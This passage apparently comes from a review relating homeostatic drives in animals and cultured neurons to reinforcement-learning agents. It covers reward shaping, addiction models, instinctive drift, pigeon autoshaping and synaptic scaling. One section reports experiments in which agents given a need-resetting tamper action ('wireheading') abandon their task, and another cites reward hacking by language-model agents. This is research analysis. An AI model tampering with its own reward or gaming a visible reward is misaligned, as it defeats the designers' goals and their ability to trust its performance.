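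Patience also weakens the drive in a way that is easy to miss. Yoshida and colleagues point out a connection with reward shaping, a technique for giving an agent extra hints during training. In its standard form, the designer picks a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is minus the drive, then

fall in drive = shaping term − (1 − γ) × next drive.

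Only the last part can affect which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, a standing deficit of 10 reduces reward by just 0.1 per step, compared with the 2 that the trainer gives for work. A patient learner would therefore accept a large and lasting deviation from its set point if the trainer's reward depended on it. If an animal won't do this, it may discount the future steeply, or its reward may include more than drive reduction.

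### Internal state as a hidden variable

The learner behaves differently at deficits of 2 and 3, even though the room, the task and the trainer's reward are the same. In machine learning, a distribution shift is a mismatch between the conditions in training and those the agent meets later. The usual examples are external, like the moved coin, but a shift in internal state can change behaviour just as much while the task stays the same.

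Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such shifts to five possible sources: the distribution of starting states, the way the agent observes the world, the way its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. Which source hunger falls under depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state includes the deficit, a hungry learner has started in an unusual state. If it doesn't, the same action in the same state now earns a different reward, so the reward seems to have changed. Hunger may also weaken the learner's movements, which changes how its actions are carried out. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify an unknown source from the interaction data alone, which is what a trainer who cannot measure the drive would have to do.

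A shift in internal state can affect skills instead of goals. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for language-model agents in which the agent's own characteristics drift during a game. Its movements may slip more often, or sensing may use more energy, although the map looks the same. Performance can drop here just as it does when the hungry learner goes to eat, so the trainer can't tell from a lower score which kind of shift has happened. To find out, the trainer has to look at what the learner does in place of the task.

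The most detailed simulation of a hidden internal state is in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017), which models rats that press a lever for infusions of cocaine. Each infusion is rewarding in the same way as food because it quickly raises a regulated variable towards its set point. It also raises the set point slightly, and the set point falls only slowly during abstinence. With one hour of access a day, the simulated set point recovers before the next session, but with six hours it doesn't. The simulated rat then needs more and more cocaine to reach the set point, so its intake escalates, as it does in real rats.

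The researchers then simulated disconnecting the lever. The agent stopped pressing, but after a free dose of cocaine it started again, although the lever still did nothing. In the model, the agent had learned that the lever was useless only when it was drug-free, and the dose returned it to a drugged state in which its old expectation about the lever was intact. A trainer who tested the agent only when it was drug-free would have concluded that it had unlearned the behaviour.

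A simulated punishment experiment closely resembles the choice between working and eating. Each infusion came with an electric shock, modelled as a fixed penalty that did not depend on the agent's internal state. The agents pressed the lever only when they were so far below their set points that the relief outweighed the shock. Once the shocks ended, agents with a history of long access soon returned to their old rate of pressing. Their raised set points made an occasional press worthwhile, so they discovered that the lever was safe. Some agents with a history of short access never tried the lever. The agents behaved differently under the same conditions because their set points differed, which an observer could not see.

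Keramati and colleagues reproduced all the rat data they present with a single set of parameter values, which makes the fit more convincing. They also tested the model on new data from 21 rats. When they cut the dose without warning from 1 to 0.125 milligrams, the rats responded in a brief burst before settling into a steady rate, much as Keramati and Gutkin had predicted for food. This result supports regulation around a set point, though not every detail of the model.

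### "Addictive" policies

An earlier model of addiction, from *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (Redish, 2004), has no needs or set points. Like many learning algorithms, it estimates the value of each situation and corrects the estimate by a prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it got. Normally, the error is zero when the estimates are right, and learning stops. In this model, the drug adds an error that no estimate can cancel, so the estimated value of situations that lead to the drug keeps rising and the agent chooses them too often.

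Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this idea to the game Snake, where a player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds and loses by hitting a wall or the snake's own body. They added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a seed but lengthened the snake by u cells instead of one, making the rest of the game harder. They trained agents on an 8 × 8 grid with k = 1.5 and u = 4, with k = 6 and u = 8, and with a worthless drug as a control. The agents in both drug conditions settled on strategies that scored lower than those of the control agents, even though the drugs counted towards their scores.

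The evidence that these agents are addicted is weak. They ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees addictive behaviour, which on their grid is (k − 1)/γ > 60. They state that the run with k = 6 satisfies it, but with their γ of 0.9, the left side is only about 5.6. Satisfying the condition would take a k above 55, and because they also require u to be larger than k, a single drug would nearly fill the grid. The experiment is better evidence that an easy immediate reward can leave a learner stuck on a poor strategy. It doesn't show a need competing with a task, because the drug's reward is fixed and the agents have no internal state to regulate.

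### Satisfied without solving the task

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a task along with a reward based on their needs. An agent can't remove more drive than it has, so one might expect this bounded reward to be safe from exploitation. Metoyer then added an action that reset the agents' needs without penalty. Researchers call it tampering, or wireheading, when an agent interferes with its own reward in this way.

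The main task was DoorKey-8x8, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of the grid and has seven actions. It earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640 for reaching the goal at step t, and nothing if it fails. In a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

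Each agent had three needs, which were to explore, to grasp and to open. They started at 0.5, grew by a fixed amount g per step, and stayed between 0 and 1. An unfamiliar view reduced the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object reduced the need to grasp by 1, and opening or closing a door did the same for the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and the agent received any fall in drive as reward, on top of the task reward:

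D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², so that D = 0.75 at the start.

The tamper action was the seventh one, "done", which normally has no effect. When Metoyer turned tampering on, "done" set all three needs to zero, so pressing it at the very start earned 0.75.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits the size of each change. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, nearly always with a discount factor of 0.99. Most runs used normalization, which rescales the "better than expected" scores within each small batch of experience. Metoyer repeated each setting in the table below with 20 random seeds and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

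| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with tampering possible | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with built-in needs solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when a tamper action let them reset those needs. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. The needs therefore helped when agents had to satisfy them in the world, but when agents could reset them, they did worse than agents with no needs at all.

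The reward does not favor abandoning the task. By the same telescoping sum as in the stability theorem, the reward from needs over an episode cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75, even with tampering. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts per task and added a press at the start and sometimes another just before the end. In the settings where agents had trained with tampering, these routes earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents earned only about 0.7 in DoorKey. In a simplified grid, the best policy also tampered once or twice and still went to the goal, earning at most 0.048 more than the best policy that never tampers.

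Metoyer's explanation for their failure is that even random behaviour earns nearly all the reward available from needs. A random agent takes each of the seven actions equally often, so it makes about 91 resets in a 640-step episode, which keeps the needs low without any skill. Most of the remaining reward comes from the goal, but a nearly random agent seldom reaches it, while it constantly gets small rewards from resetting. These frequent rewards may also set the scale when each batch is normalized, so that the rare success has little effect.

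Several findings fit this account. The DoorKey agents collected 93–96% of the maximum reward from needs, while their choices stayed close to random. They picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but left the door shut in more than 80%. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before they declined. Most had apparently reached the goal by luck and learned little from it. Metoyer did not test the explanation, and the part about normalization is hard to check because agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey without normalization. The experiments also did not vary the PPO setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal here.

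By the definitions used for CoinRun, this is a failure to learn rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agents never acquired a skill that they could redirect towards a wrong goal. They also didn't use the tamper action consistently. They chose it on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19–27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for a random agent. The Tokyo robot's three unsuccessful runs look similar, although nobody has shown that relief played a part in them.

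A different failure in DoorKey looks more like a competing goal. When needs grew quickly and tampering was impossible, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved their need to grasp. No agents did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. This wasn't the best policy either, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned normalization off, and it did not last in KeyCorridor, so it seems to depend on the training method as well as the drive.

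A small penalty for tampering got agents to solve the task again. With slow growth and normalization on, agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01 per press, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. In the simplified grid, tampering stopped being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at 0.1 and only 3 of the 20 would solve the task. The paper reports all 9 of its failed hypotheses, out of 23, including this one. That openness makes the results easier to trust, but they come from one algorithm and two small tasks.

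In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found a similar pattern in language models playing text versions of classic safety tests. Reinforcement learning made the models better at collecting the visible reward but widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The models were competent enough at the start to lock into strategies that brought immediate reward before they had discovered safer ones. Metoyer notes that in one of these tests the exploit also scores higher on the reward used in training, so the specification was at fault there. In DoorKey, the specification favoured solving the task, but the learner still failed to learn to do so. A trainer who suspects this problem could start by measuring how much relief a purely random learner gets, which Metoyer did not do.

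## Do built-in drives override training in animals?

Animals are born with their needs, unlike the DoorKey agents, whose needs a programmer specified. Psychologists have recorded many cases in which a well-trained animal stopped doing what its trainer rewarded. In the most famous ones, however, the new behaviour also meant the animal got less food, so it did not help satisfy hunger either. Built-in tendencies can clearly override training, but only some of them resemble the drives in homeostatic reinforcement learning.

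### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by the time they described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). One pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each food reward. It worked quickly at first, but over the following weeks it began to drop each coin repeatedly on the way, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually the pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins 6 feet and did not earn enough to eat. The same thing happened with other pigs, one after another.

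A raccoon that had to put two coins in a metal box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out. This behaviour got worse over time, although rubbing never brought food. The Brelands pointed out that pigs root for food and raccoons rub the shells off crayfish. They called the gradual shift from a trained response to such behaviour instinctive drift.

The rooting grew stronger when the trainers made the pigs much hungrier, although they had first suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough. Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts the opposite. Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, so the pigs should have carried their coins straight to the bank instead of rooting, which used energy and delayed the meal. In the work-or-eat example, the learner abandons the task because eating lowers its drive more, but for the pigs, completing the trained task was also the quickest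 way to get food.

Some other explanation is therefore needed. One candidate is the fixed action pattern, a built-in sequence of movements that a particular kind of object sets off. Another is that repeated pairing had made the coin a signal for food, and the pig treated the signal as it would treat food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) proposed a more general account in which reward only selects among behaviours that other processes have already produced, much as natural selection acts on existing variation. They listed instinctive drift among the findings their account could explain.

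The pigs do not fit the definition of goal misgeneralization well because their task did not change. Two of the chicken exhibits fit better because the reward had been correct, the situation later differed from training, and the birds were capable of the intended behaviour. In one, a hen pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and if the ball reached the back fence she ran to the other end of her cage to eat. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained hens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never had access to the ball, and chasing it never earned them food. The trainers had to put the cage back. In the other exhibit, chickens learned to peck stationary plastic capsules off a slide. Once the capsules began to roll down it, about 20% of the birds started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

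These are trainers' observations, with no control groups and no counts for the pigs. The Brelands also accepted that accidental reward might explain one of their cases, a "dancing" chicken that only had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds. More than half the birds trained for a similar exhibit scratched at the platform while they waited, and food followed the scratching. Accidental reward explains the pigs' behavior less well, because every dropped coin delayed their food.

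### Pigeons that peck away their food

A laboratory experiment with pigeons isolates the same problem. If a small disc, called a key, lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start pecking it even though they would get the food anyway. Brown and Jenkins discovered this in a 1968 study in which 68 of 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026). This is Pavlovian learning, in which a cue comes to set off a response because it predicts something important, whether or not the response achieves anything. In instrumental learning, by contrast, the animal learns from the results of its actions.

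Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, put the two kinds of learning in conflict. They lit the key for 6 seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten birds trained this way from the start began pecking, and nine persisted. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only one bird in the experiment collected more than 90% of the available food.

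A learner that maximizes drive reduction would not peck the key. Habit doesn't explain the pecking either, at least for those ten birds, because food had never followed a peck on the same trial.

The pigeons may have pecked because turning off the light had become rewarding, since on trials without a peck it went off just as food arrived. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested this by leaving the light on after a peck, and pigeons still pecked on 50–66% of trials. Pecking therefore doesn't require this reward, though the reward could still have added to the pecking in the original experiment.

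The pigeons were sensitive to the rule that pecking cancelled food. In their third experiment, Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time but had no effect on the food. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to that key, and they switched when the keys swapped roles. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared red-key trials, where pecking cancelled food, with white-key trials, where it made no difference. They also found that pigeons were sensitive to the rule but kept pecking.

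Two further results suggest that the pecks are part of feeding behaviour. *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) distinguished brief pecks from longer ones. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed how often the birds made long pecks but had little effect on brief ones, which the paper attributed to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck would cancel either. The birds pecked on food trials, losing the food, but did not peck on shock trials, when pecking would have prevented the shock.

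Pigeons do not always keep pecking when pecks cancel food. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria and colleagues, 2006), 12 birds nearly stopped pecking under this rule. Their average fell to 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate expected without training. The key stayed lit after a peck, but it also did in Schwartz's experiment, so this feature probably cannot explain the conflicting results by itself.

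Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed. Their model contains two learning systems. A planning system learns what each action leads to, and works out that pecking forfeits the food. A cue system attaches a value V to each object according to how well it predicts food, without considering what the action will do. The two are combined with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

score of pecking = (1 − ω) × planned advantage of pecking + ω × V

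Refraining gets no bonus from the cue system. Suppose refraining has a score of 0, the planned advantage of pecking is −1, and V is 0.5. A bird with ω = 0.2 gives pecking a score of −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 and will usually refrain. With ω = 0.9, the score is −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, so the bird will usually peck even though its planning system correctly favors refraining. Training does not resolve the conflict, because V falls when the bird pecks and gets no food, but rises again whenever the bird refrains and food follows the light. Simulated birds with a high ω lost almost half their rewards and did not improve.

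The model reproduces both sets of results, largely through changes to ω. But Lesaint and colleagues chose the parameters by hand, and the model doesn't explain why nearly all the birds in one laboratory were cue-driven and those in the other were not. The researchers mention breeding, housing and earlier training as possible influences.

Cue-driven responses interfere with earning rewards in other species too. Lesaint and colleagues cite chicks that could not learn to run away from visible food in order to get it, and people who struggled to learn to hold still for a reward. Lewon and Domjan describe an early experiment by Estes and Skinner in which rats pressed a lever for food while a tone occasionally warned of a shock. The rats almost completely stopped pressing during the tone and resumed afterwards, although the food schedule had not changed. They clearly still knew how to press the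 lever. Stopping did not prevent the shock, so it looks more like an automatic response to danger than a skilled attempt to stay safe.

### Salt appetite

Research on salt provides much better evidence for a homeostatic drive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting*," trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the chamber walls. After one lever appeared, the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, in its mouth through an implanted tube. The rats hated it. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

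After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change significantly. The rats tasted the salt solution again only after this test, and now they licked their lips and paws as they would for something sweet. When their sodium had recovered, the lever attracted them much less.

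The rats had not tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not have learned the lever's new value from experience. The homeostatic formula gives that value without new experience, because the same squirt of salt that pushes a normal rat past its set point reduces a depleted rat's deficit. A rat that has learned that the lever signals salt can apply the formula to its current sodium level and reverse its response immediately, while a rat that has stored only the old negative value will keep avoiding the lever until new experience corrects it.

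Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, likewise distinguish model-free learners, which store values from past experience, from model-based learners, which store what leads to what and calculate values when they need them. Dayan and Berridge conclude that even Pavlovian responses can be model-based, since values stored from past experience would have included nothing good about intense salt.

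Berridge's preferred explanation does not use drive reduction. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang and colleagues let the brain's current state adjust the learned value of a cue through a factor κ. Leaving out later rewards, the rule is

current value = learned value + log κ.

When κ = 1, its logarithm is zero and the cue keeps its old value. For a learned value of −2, the cue becomes attractive once log κ exceeds 2. This fits the result, but κ must apply specifically to salt. A general boost should also have made the sugar lever more attractive, unless the rats already liked it as much as they could. The homeostatic formula explains why the change was specific to salt, because sugar does not reduce a sodium deficit. But Keramati and Gutkin's version predicts that a large deficit in one variable makes rewards for the others less valuable, and the rats did not show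 a significant loss of interest in the sugar lever. With 12 rats, this is only weak evidence against that prediction.

Brain recordings also suggest that bodily need affects the reward signal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings of dopamine neurons in rats tasting salt. When the rats had enough sodium, the neurons' activity fell below normal in response to the taste. After sodium depletion, the neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar.

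The same reversal does not always occur immediately in deliberate actions, although drive reduction alone would predict it. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-depleted rats failed to perform an action that had produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. Other experiments found an immediate increase in pressing a lever that had been paired with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results depend on whether a distinctive cue is present to attract the rat. If so, the drive can act through a cue before it affects the system that plans actions.

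As in the cocaine simulation, the rats' earlier behaviour did not predict the change. But nobody had trained the rats to avoid the salt lever as a task, so the experiment shows that a drive can reverse a learned preference, not that it can override a trainer's goal.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation experiments test whether an animal works for a reward because it currently wants it. The researcher trains an animal to press a lever for a particular food, then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. During the test, the lever delivers no food, so the animal can't learn from pressing it that the food has lost its appeal. If the animal presses less, it must be using what it knows about the outcome and its present value. Sated animals generally press less unless the behaviour has become a habit.

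Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts the drop in pressing, since food brings no reward to an animal at its set point. It can explain the habit only with an added assumption about how animals store values. Dayan and Berridge describe one reason for an animal to use both planning and stored values. Planning makes good use of little experience but requires difficult calculations, while stored values are quick to use but take a lot of experience to become accurate. An animal might therefore plan early in training and rely on stored values later.

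Salt depletion and satiety may affect behavior differently. An animal may have to taste a food while in a new state of need before its planned actions change, which researchers call incentive learning. A rat that has only ever been hungry has no memory of the food being unappealing, just as the salt-depleted rats had no memory of salt being pleasant. Feeding the rat until it is full provides that experience, at least for the food it has just eaten, but injecting a drug that changes its need does not.

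An animal that plans will stop working for food when it is full. Longer training may turn the work into a habit and make it more reliable, but the animal will then be slower to respond when the trainer changes the reward.

Cue-driven responses can depend on satiety too. In an experiment summarised on the website Behaviorist Book Club, guinea pigs kept at 85% of their normal weight reliably touched a lever that appeared before food. They seldom touched it when the same food was freely available, but they continued if the free food was of a different kind. If they had been regulating only their energy, either kind of free food should have reduced their touching, so they seem to have wanted a particular food. Unlike most of Williams and Williams's pigeons, they also touched the lever much less once touching it cancelled the food.

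### Steering animals through the brain

A trainer might try to bypass a drive that changes the value of ordinary rewards by stimulating the brain directly. Researchers have steered rats this way, using pulses to a brain area that processes whisker signals as cues to turn and pulses to a reward pathway as rewards. The reward pulses do not fill the rat's stomach, so satiety should not cancel their effect as it does with food, although hunger or fear could still compete with them.

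Animals still show built-in behaviors when the reward is direct brain stimulation. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which a lever slid out for 15 seconds before each reward. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was brain stimulation. In both cases they approached the lever even though they did not need to touch it.

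A pulse of brain stimulation also doesn't reliably determine what the animal wants. Anselme (2016) cites a 1970 study by Valenstein and colleagues in which stimulating a rat's hypothalamus made it eat when food was present. The researchers then replaced the food with a water spout. After a few days, the same kind of stimulation began to make the rat drink, and it continued to drink even when the food was back. The rat's behavior depended on its surroundings and recent experience as well as on the stimulation.

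Insects steered by electronic backpacks raise another problem, because the electrodes often stimulate their antennae or muscles. If current makes a muscle contract, the insect has not learned a goal that could generalize wrongly. If the insect later stops responding, it may have got used to the pulses. Demonstrations of steering are weak evidence about competing drives unless researchers also record refusals. A more informative experiment would steer a trained rat past food at several levels of hunger and check that it still responded to the same pulses when the food was gone.

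### Several decision systems in one brain

Drives are themselves proxies for survival and reproduction, which natural selection favours. Proxy failure occurs when something optimizes a proxy so hard that the proxy no longer tracks the real target. Drug addiction and overeating are examples.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* that brains protect themselves by having many proxies for fitness at once. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, each with its own built-in behaviour. Other circuits learn more flexible goals that serve these basic drives. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compare the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, to a parliament that arbitrates between these goals, which often conflict. On their view, the proxies approximate fitness better in balance than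 any one does alone, and addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

*Dynamic diversity* is a short commentary that argues from examples rather than a direct test. The salt experiments give it some support. A rat that relied only on remembered values would have avoided the one lever associated with what its body needed, and the cue-driven response corrected this at once. In the pigeons, a similar response caused the problem by overruling a planning system that had apparently learned the rule. Having several systems therefore helps only if the brain gives each the right weight for the situation. Lesaint and colleagues suspect that the two systems evolved to cooperate, since quick reactions to cues usually help an animal catch food, and approaching food rarely makes it disappear in nature.

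Such conflicts are less rare in training, where a person decides what earns the food. A mixture of drives and decision systems may protect the animal's fitness, but none of the built-in systems evolved to serve the trainer's goal. A pig's rooting and a pigeon's pecking are useful in almost every setting except the ones people have arranged for them.

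## What do cultured neurons regulate on their own?

Unlike a pig, which is still driven by hunger and an instinct to root during training, a culture has no body to feed and gets nutrients from the surrounding liquid whatever it does. The best-studied variable that cultured neurons regulate is their own electrical activity, a process called homeostatic plasticity. Researchers usually study it by adding a drug that silences or excites a culture, then waiting a day or two to see how the neurons have adjusted.

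### Synaptic scaling

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike that reaches a synapse releases a chemical transmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. In synaptic scaling, a neuron responds to a lasting change in activity by strengthening or weakening its excitatory synapses together. *Homeostatic synaptic scaling*, a 2018 review, traces the discovery to experiments on cultures about 20 years earlier. Silencing a culture with tetrodotoxin, a toxin that blocks spikes, strengthened its synapses. Bicuculline, a drug that blocks inhibition, raised firing rates at first, but within 48 hours the synapses had weakened and firing was close to normal again.

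Researchers usually measure such changes by recording the tiny currents that appear in a neuron when a synapse releases a packet of transmitter without a spike. In *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors*, 48 hours of tetrodotoxin raised the average current in mouse cortical neurons by 42%, from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes. *Homeostatic regulation of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission in two steps* reports an increase of about a third in hippocampal cultures after one to four days of silence. But the currents that spikes produced in those cultures did not grow, so synapses that look stronger on this measure do not always send stronger signals.

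Scaling preserves the relative strengths of a neuron's synapses if it is multiplicative, meaning that all of them change by the same factor. Suppose training has made one synapse three times as strong as its neighbour. Multiplying strengths of 3 and 1 by 1.4 gives 4.2 and 1.4, which keeps the ratio at three to one. The 42% increase was consistent with multiplicative scaling. In *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity*, however, the same toxin strengthened synapses by unequal factors, which could distort a trained pattern.

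It is also unclear what the neuron monitors. Tetrodotoxin stops a neuron from firing, but it also reduces the transmitter the neuron receives. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* attributes the strengthening of synapses to the loss of transmitter. To separate the two causes, the study used a second drug to enlarge the remaining transmitter currents while spikes stayed blocked. If its conclusion is correct, this kind of scaling regulates a neuron's input and affects its firing rate only indirectly.

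Neurons can also change the number of their synapses, though not always in a direction that compensates for a change in input. In *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, a partial block of excitatory transmission in mouse brain slices increased the density of spines, the small bumps on a neuron that carry most excitatory synapses, but a complete block reduced their density.

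### Changes in excitability

A neuron can also adjust how strongly it responds to a given input by changing the ion channels in its membrane. In *N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors mediate activity-dependent down-regulation of potassium channel genes*, researchers blocked NMDA receptors in hippocampal cultures for 48 hours. Excitatory synapses use these receptors, which are important for learning. When the researchers then injected a current of 100 picoamperes into single neurons, the treated neurons fired 34.6 times per second, compared with 26.7 for untreated ones. The treated neurons also had lower expression of genes for potassium channels, which normally restrain firing.

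Such adjustments can overshoot, so a network that compensates for a disturbance does not necessarily return to its original state. In *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures*, researchers silenced slices of mouse cortex for 5 or 10 days. The circuits were still hyperexcitable three days after the silencing ended.

### The average holds while single neurons drift

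The clearest evidence of a set point comes from recordings of whole networks. Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks*, treated mouse hippocampal cultures with baclofen, which reduces neurotransmitter release. The mean firing rate fell immediately to 1.2% of its starting value. With baclofen still present, it climbed back to 57% after one day and 103% after two.

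After two days in a dish, the baclofen was still active enough that liquid from the dish nearly silenced a fresh culture. When the researchers washed the drug out of a recovered culture, its firing rate rose to about three times the original level, as one would expect if the network had been compensating for the drug.

Most single neurons did not return to their earlier firing rates. After two days in baclofen, only 11% of the units that Slomowitz and colleagues tracked were firing at their original rate, and even in untreated cultures only 23% were. The overall distribution of rates looked the same as before, so some neurons had sped up while others had slowed down. Imaging of 192 individually identified neurons showed the same pattern, so errors in tracking cells with electrodes are unlikely to explain the result. Slomowitz and colleagues conclude that regulation follows network-level rules,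 because a set point inside each neuron would not produce this result.

Other experiments suggest that the mean firing rate may not be the variable that cultures regulate. Lakhani, Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues (2024), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Spike Rate within Bursts in Two Distinct Preparations*, excited nine cultures of mouse cortex with bicuculline and followed each one for 24 hours. The average firing rate rose and then recovered, but many individual cultures did not follow this pattern. Two became much quieter from the start and stayed that way. The firing rate within bursts, the short periods when much of a culture fires together, recovered reliably. It rose in all nine cultures within half an hour and was back to normal after about six hours. The researchers found the same recovery in the spinal cords of chick embryos.

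They measured recovery with an index:

recovery = (peak in the first hour − value at 24 hours) / (peak in the first hour − value in untreated cultures at 24 hours)

A variable that rises to 5 times its baseline and falls back to 2, while untreated cultures stay at 1, has recovered by 3/4, or 75%. Recovery averaged 90% for the firing rate within bursts and −37% for the overall rate. The second figure exaggerates the contrast. Recovery is divided by the initial response to the drug, so a culture that hardly responds can produce an extreme value. Still, an average over cultures can clearly hide networks that never recovered. Lakhani and colleagues also excited cortical cultures for one day, whereas Slomowitz and colleagues suppressed hippocampal cultures for two, so both results could be right. Anyone arguing that a culture's drive competed with its training would have to specify which of these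 variables the drive protects.

### Moving the set point

If a drug lowers a network's firing rate and the rate stays low, the drug may have disabled the network's regulation or changed its target, or set point. In *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*, Styr, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed that a treatment has moved the set point if it changes the rate lastingly without triggering compensation, and if the network then returns to the new rate after being pushed either up or down.

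The researchers treated hippocampal cultures with teriflunomide, which inhibits an enzyme in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. The mean firing rate fell from 5.4 to 2.5 spikes per second, with no sign of recovery over two days. When they then added baclofen, firing fell further but returned to the new, lower level over the next two days. In other treated cultures, a drug that increases excitation raised the rate, which then settled at the lower level again. A different drug that impairs mitochondria more generally also lowered the rate, by about 42%, but afterwards the networks could not recover properly from baclofen. Apparently, teriflunomide had changed the networks' target firing rate, while the other drug had damaged their ability to regulate it.

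Styr and colleagues report that each network returned to its own previous level of activity, which partly answers the concern about averages. But their criteria do not establish whether that level is a set point or a settling point, because a marble in a tilted bowl would also meet them. To show that neurons compare their activity with a target, researchers would need to find the sensor. Styr and colleagues leave open whether teriflunomide acts on one.

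Blocking NMDA receptors also moves the set point. *NMDA receptors regulate the firing rate set point of hippocampal circuits* (Ruggiero, Heim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a continuous block lowered the firing rate of networks outside the body, but they could still recover from disturbances. In the hippocampus of living mice, the block reduced firing without triggering compensation, and single neurons kept drifting as before. This complicates studies of learning in a dish, because blocking these receptors is a natural way to test whether a change in behaviour depends on synaptic learning, but doing so may also alter the target of the suspected drive.

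### Could homeostasis erase training?

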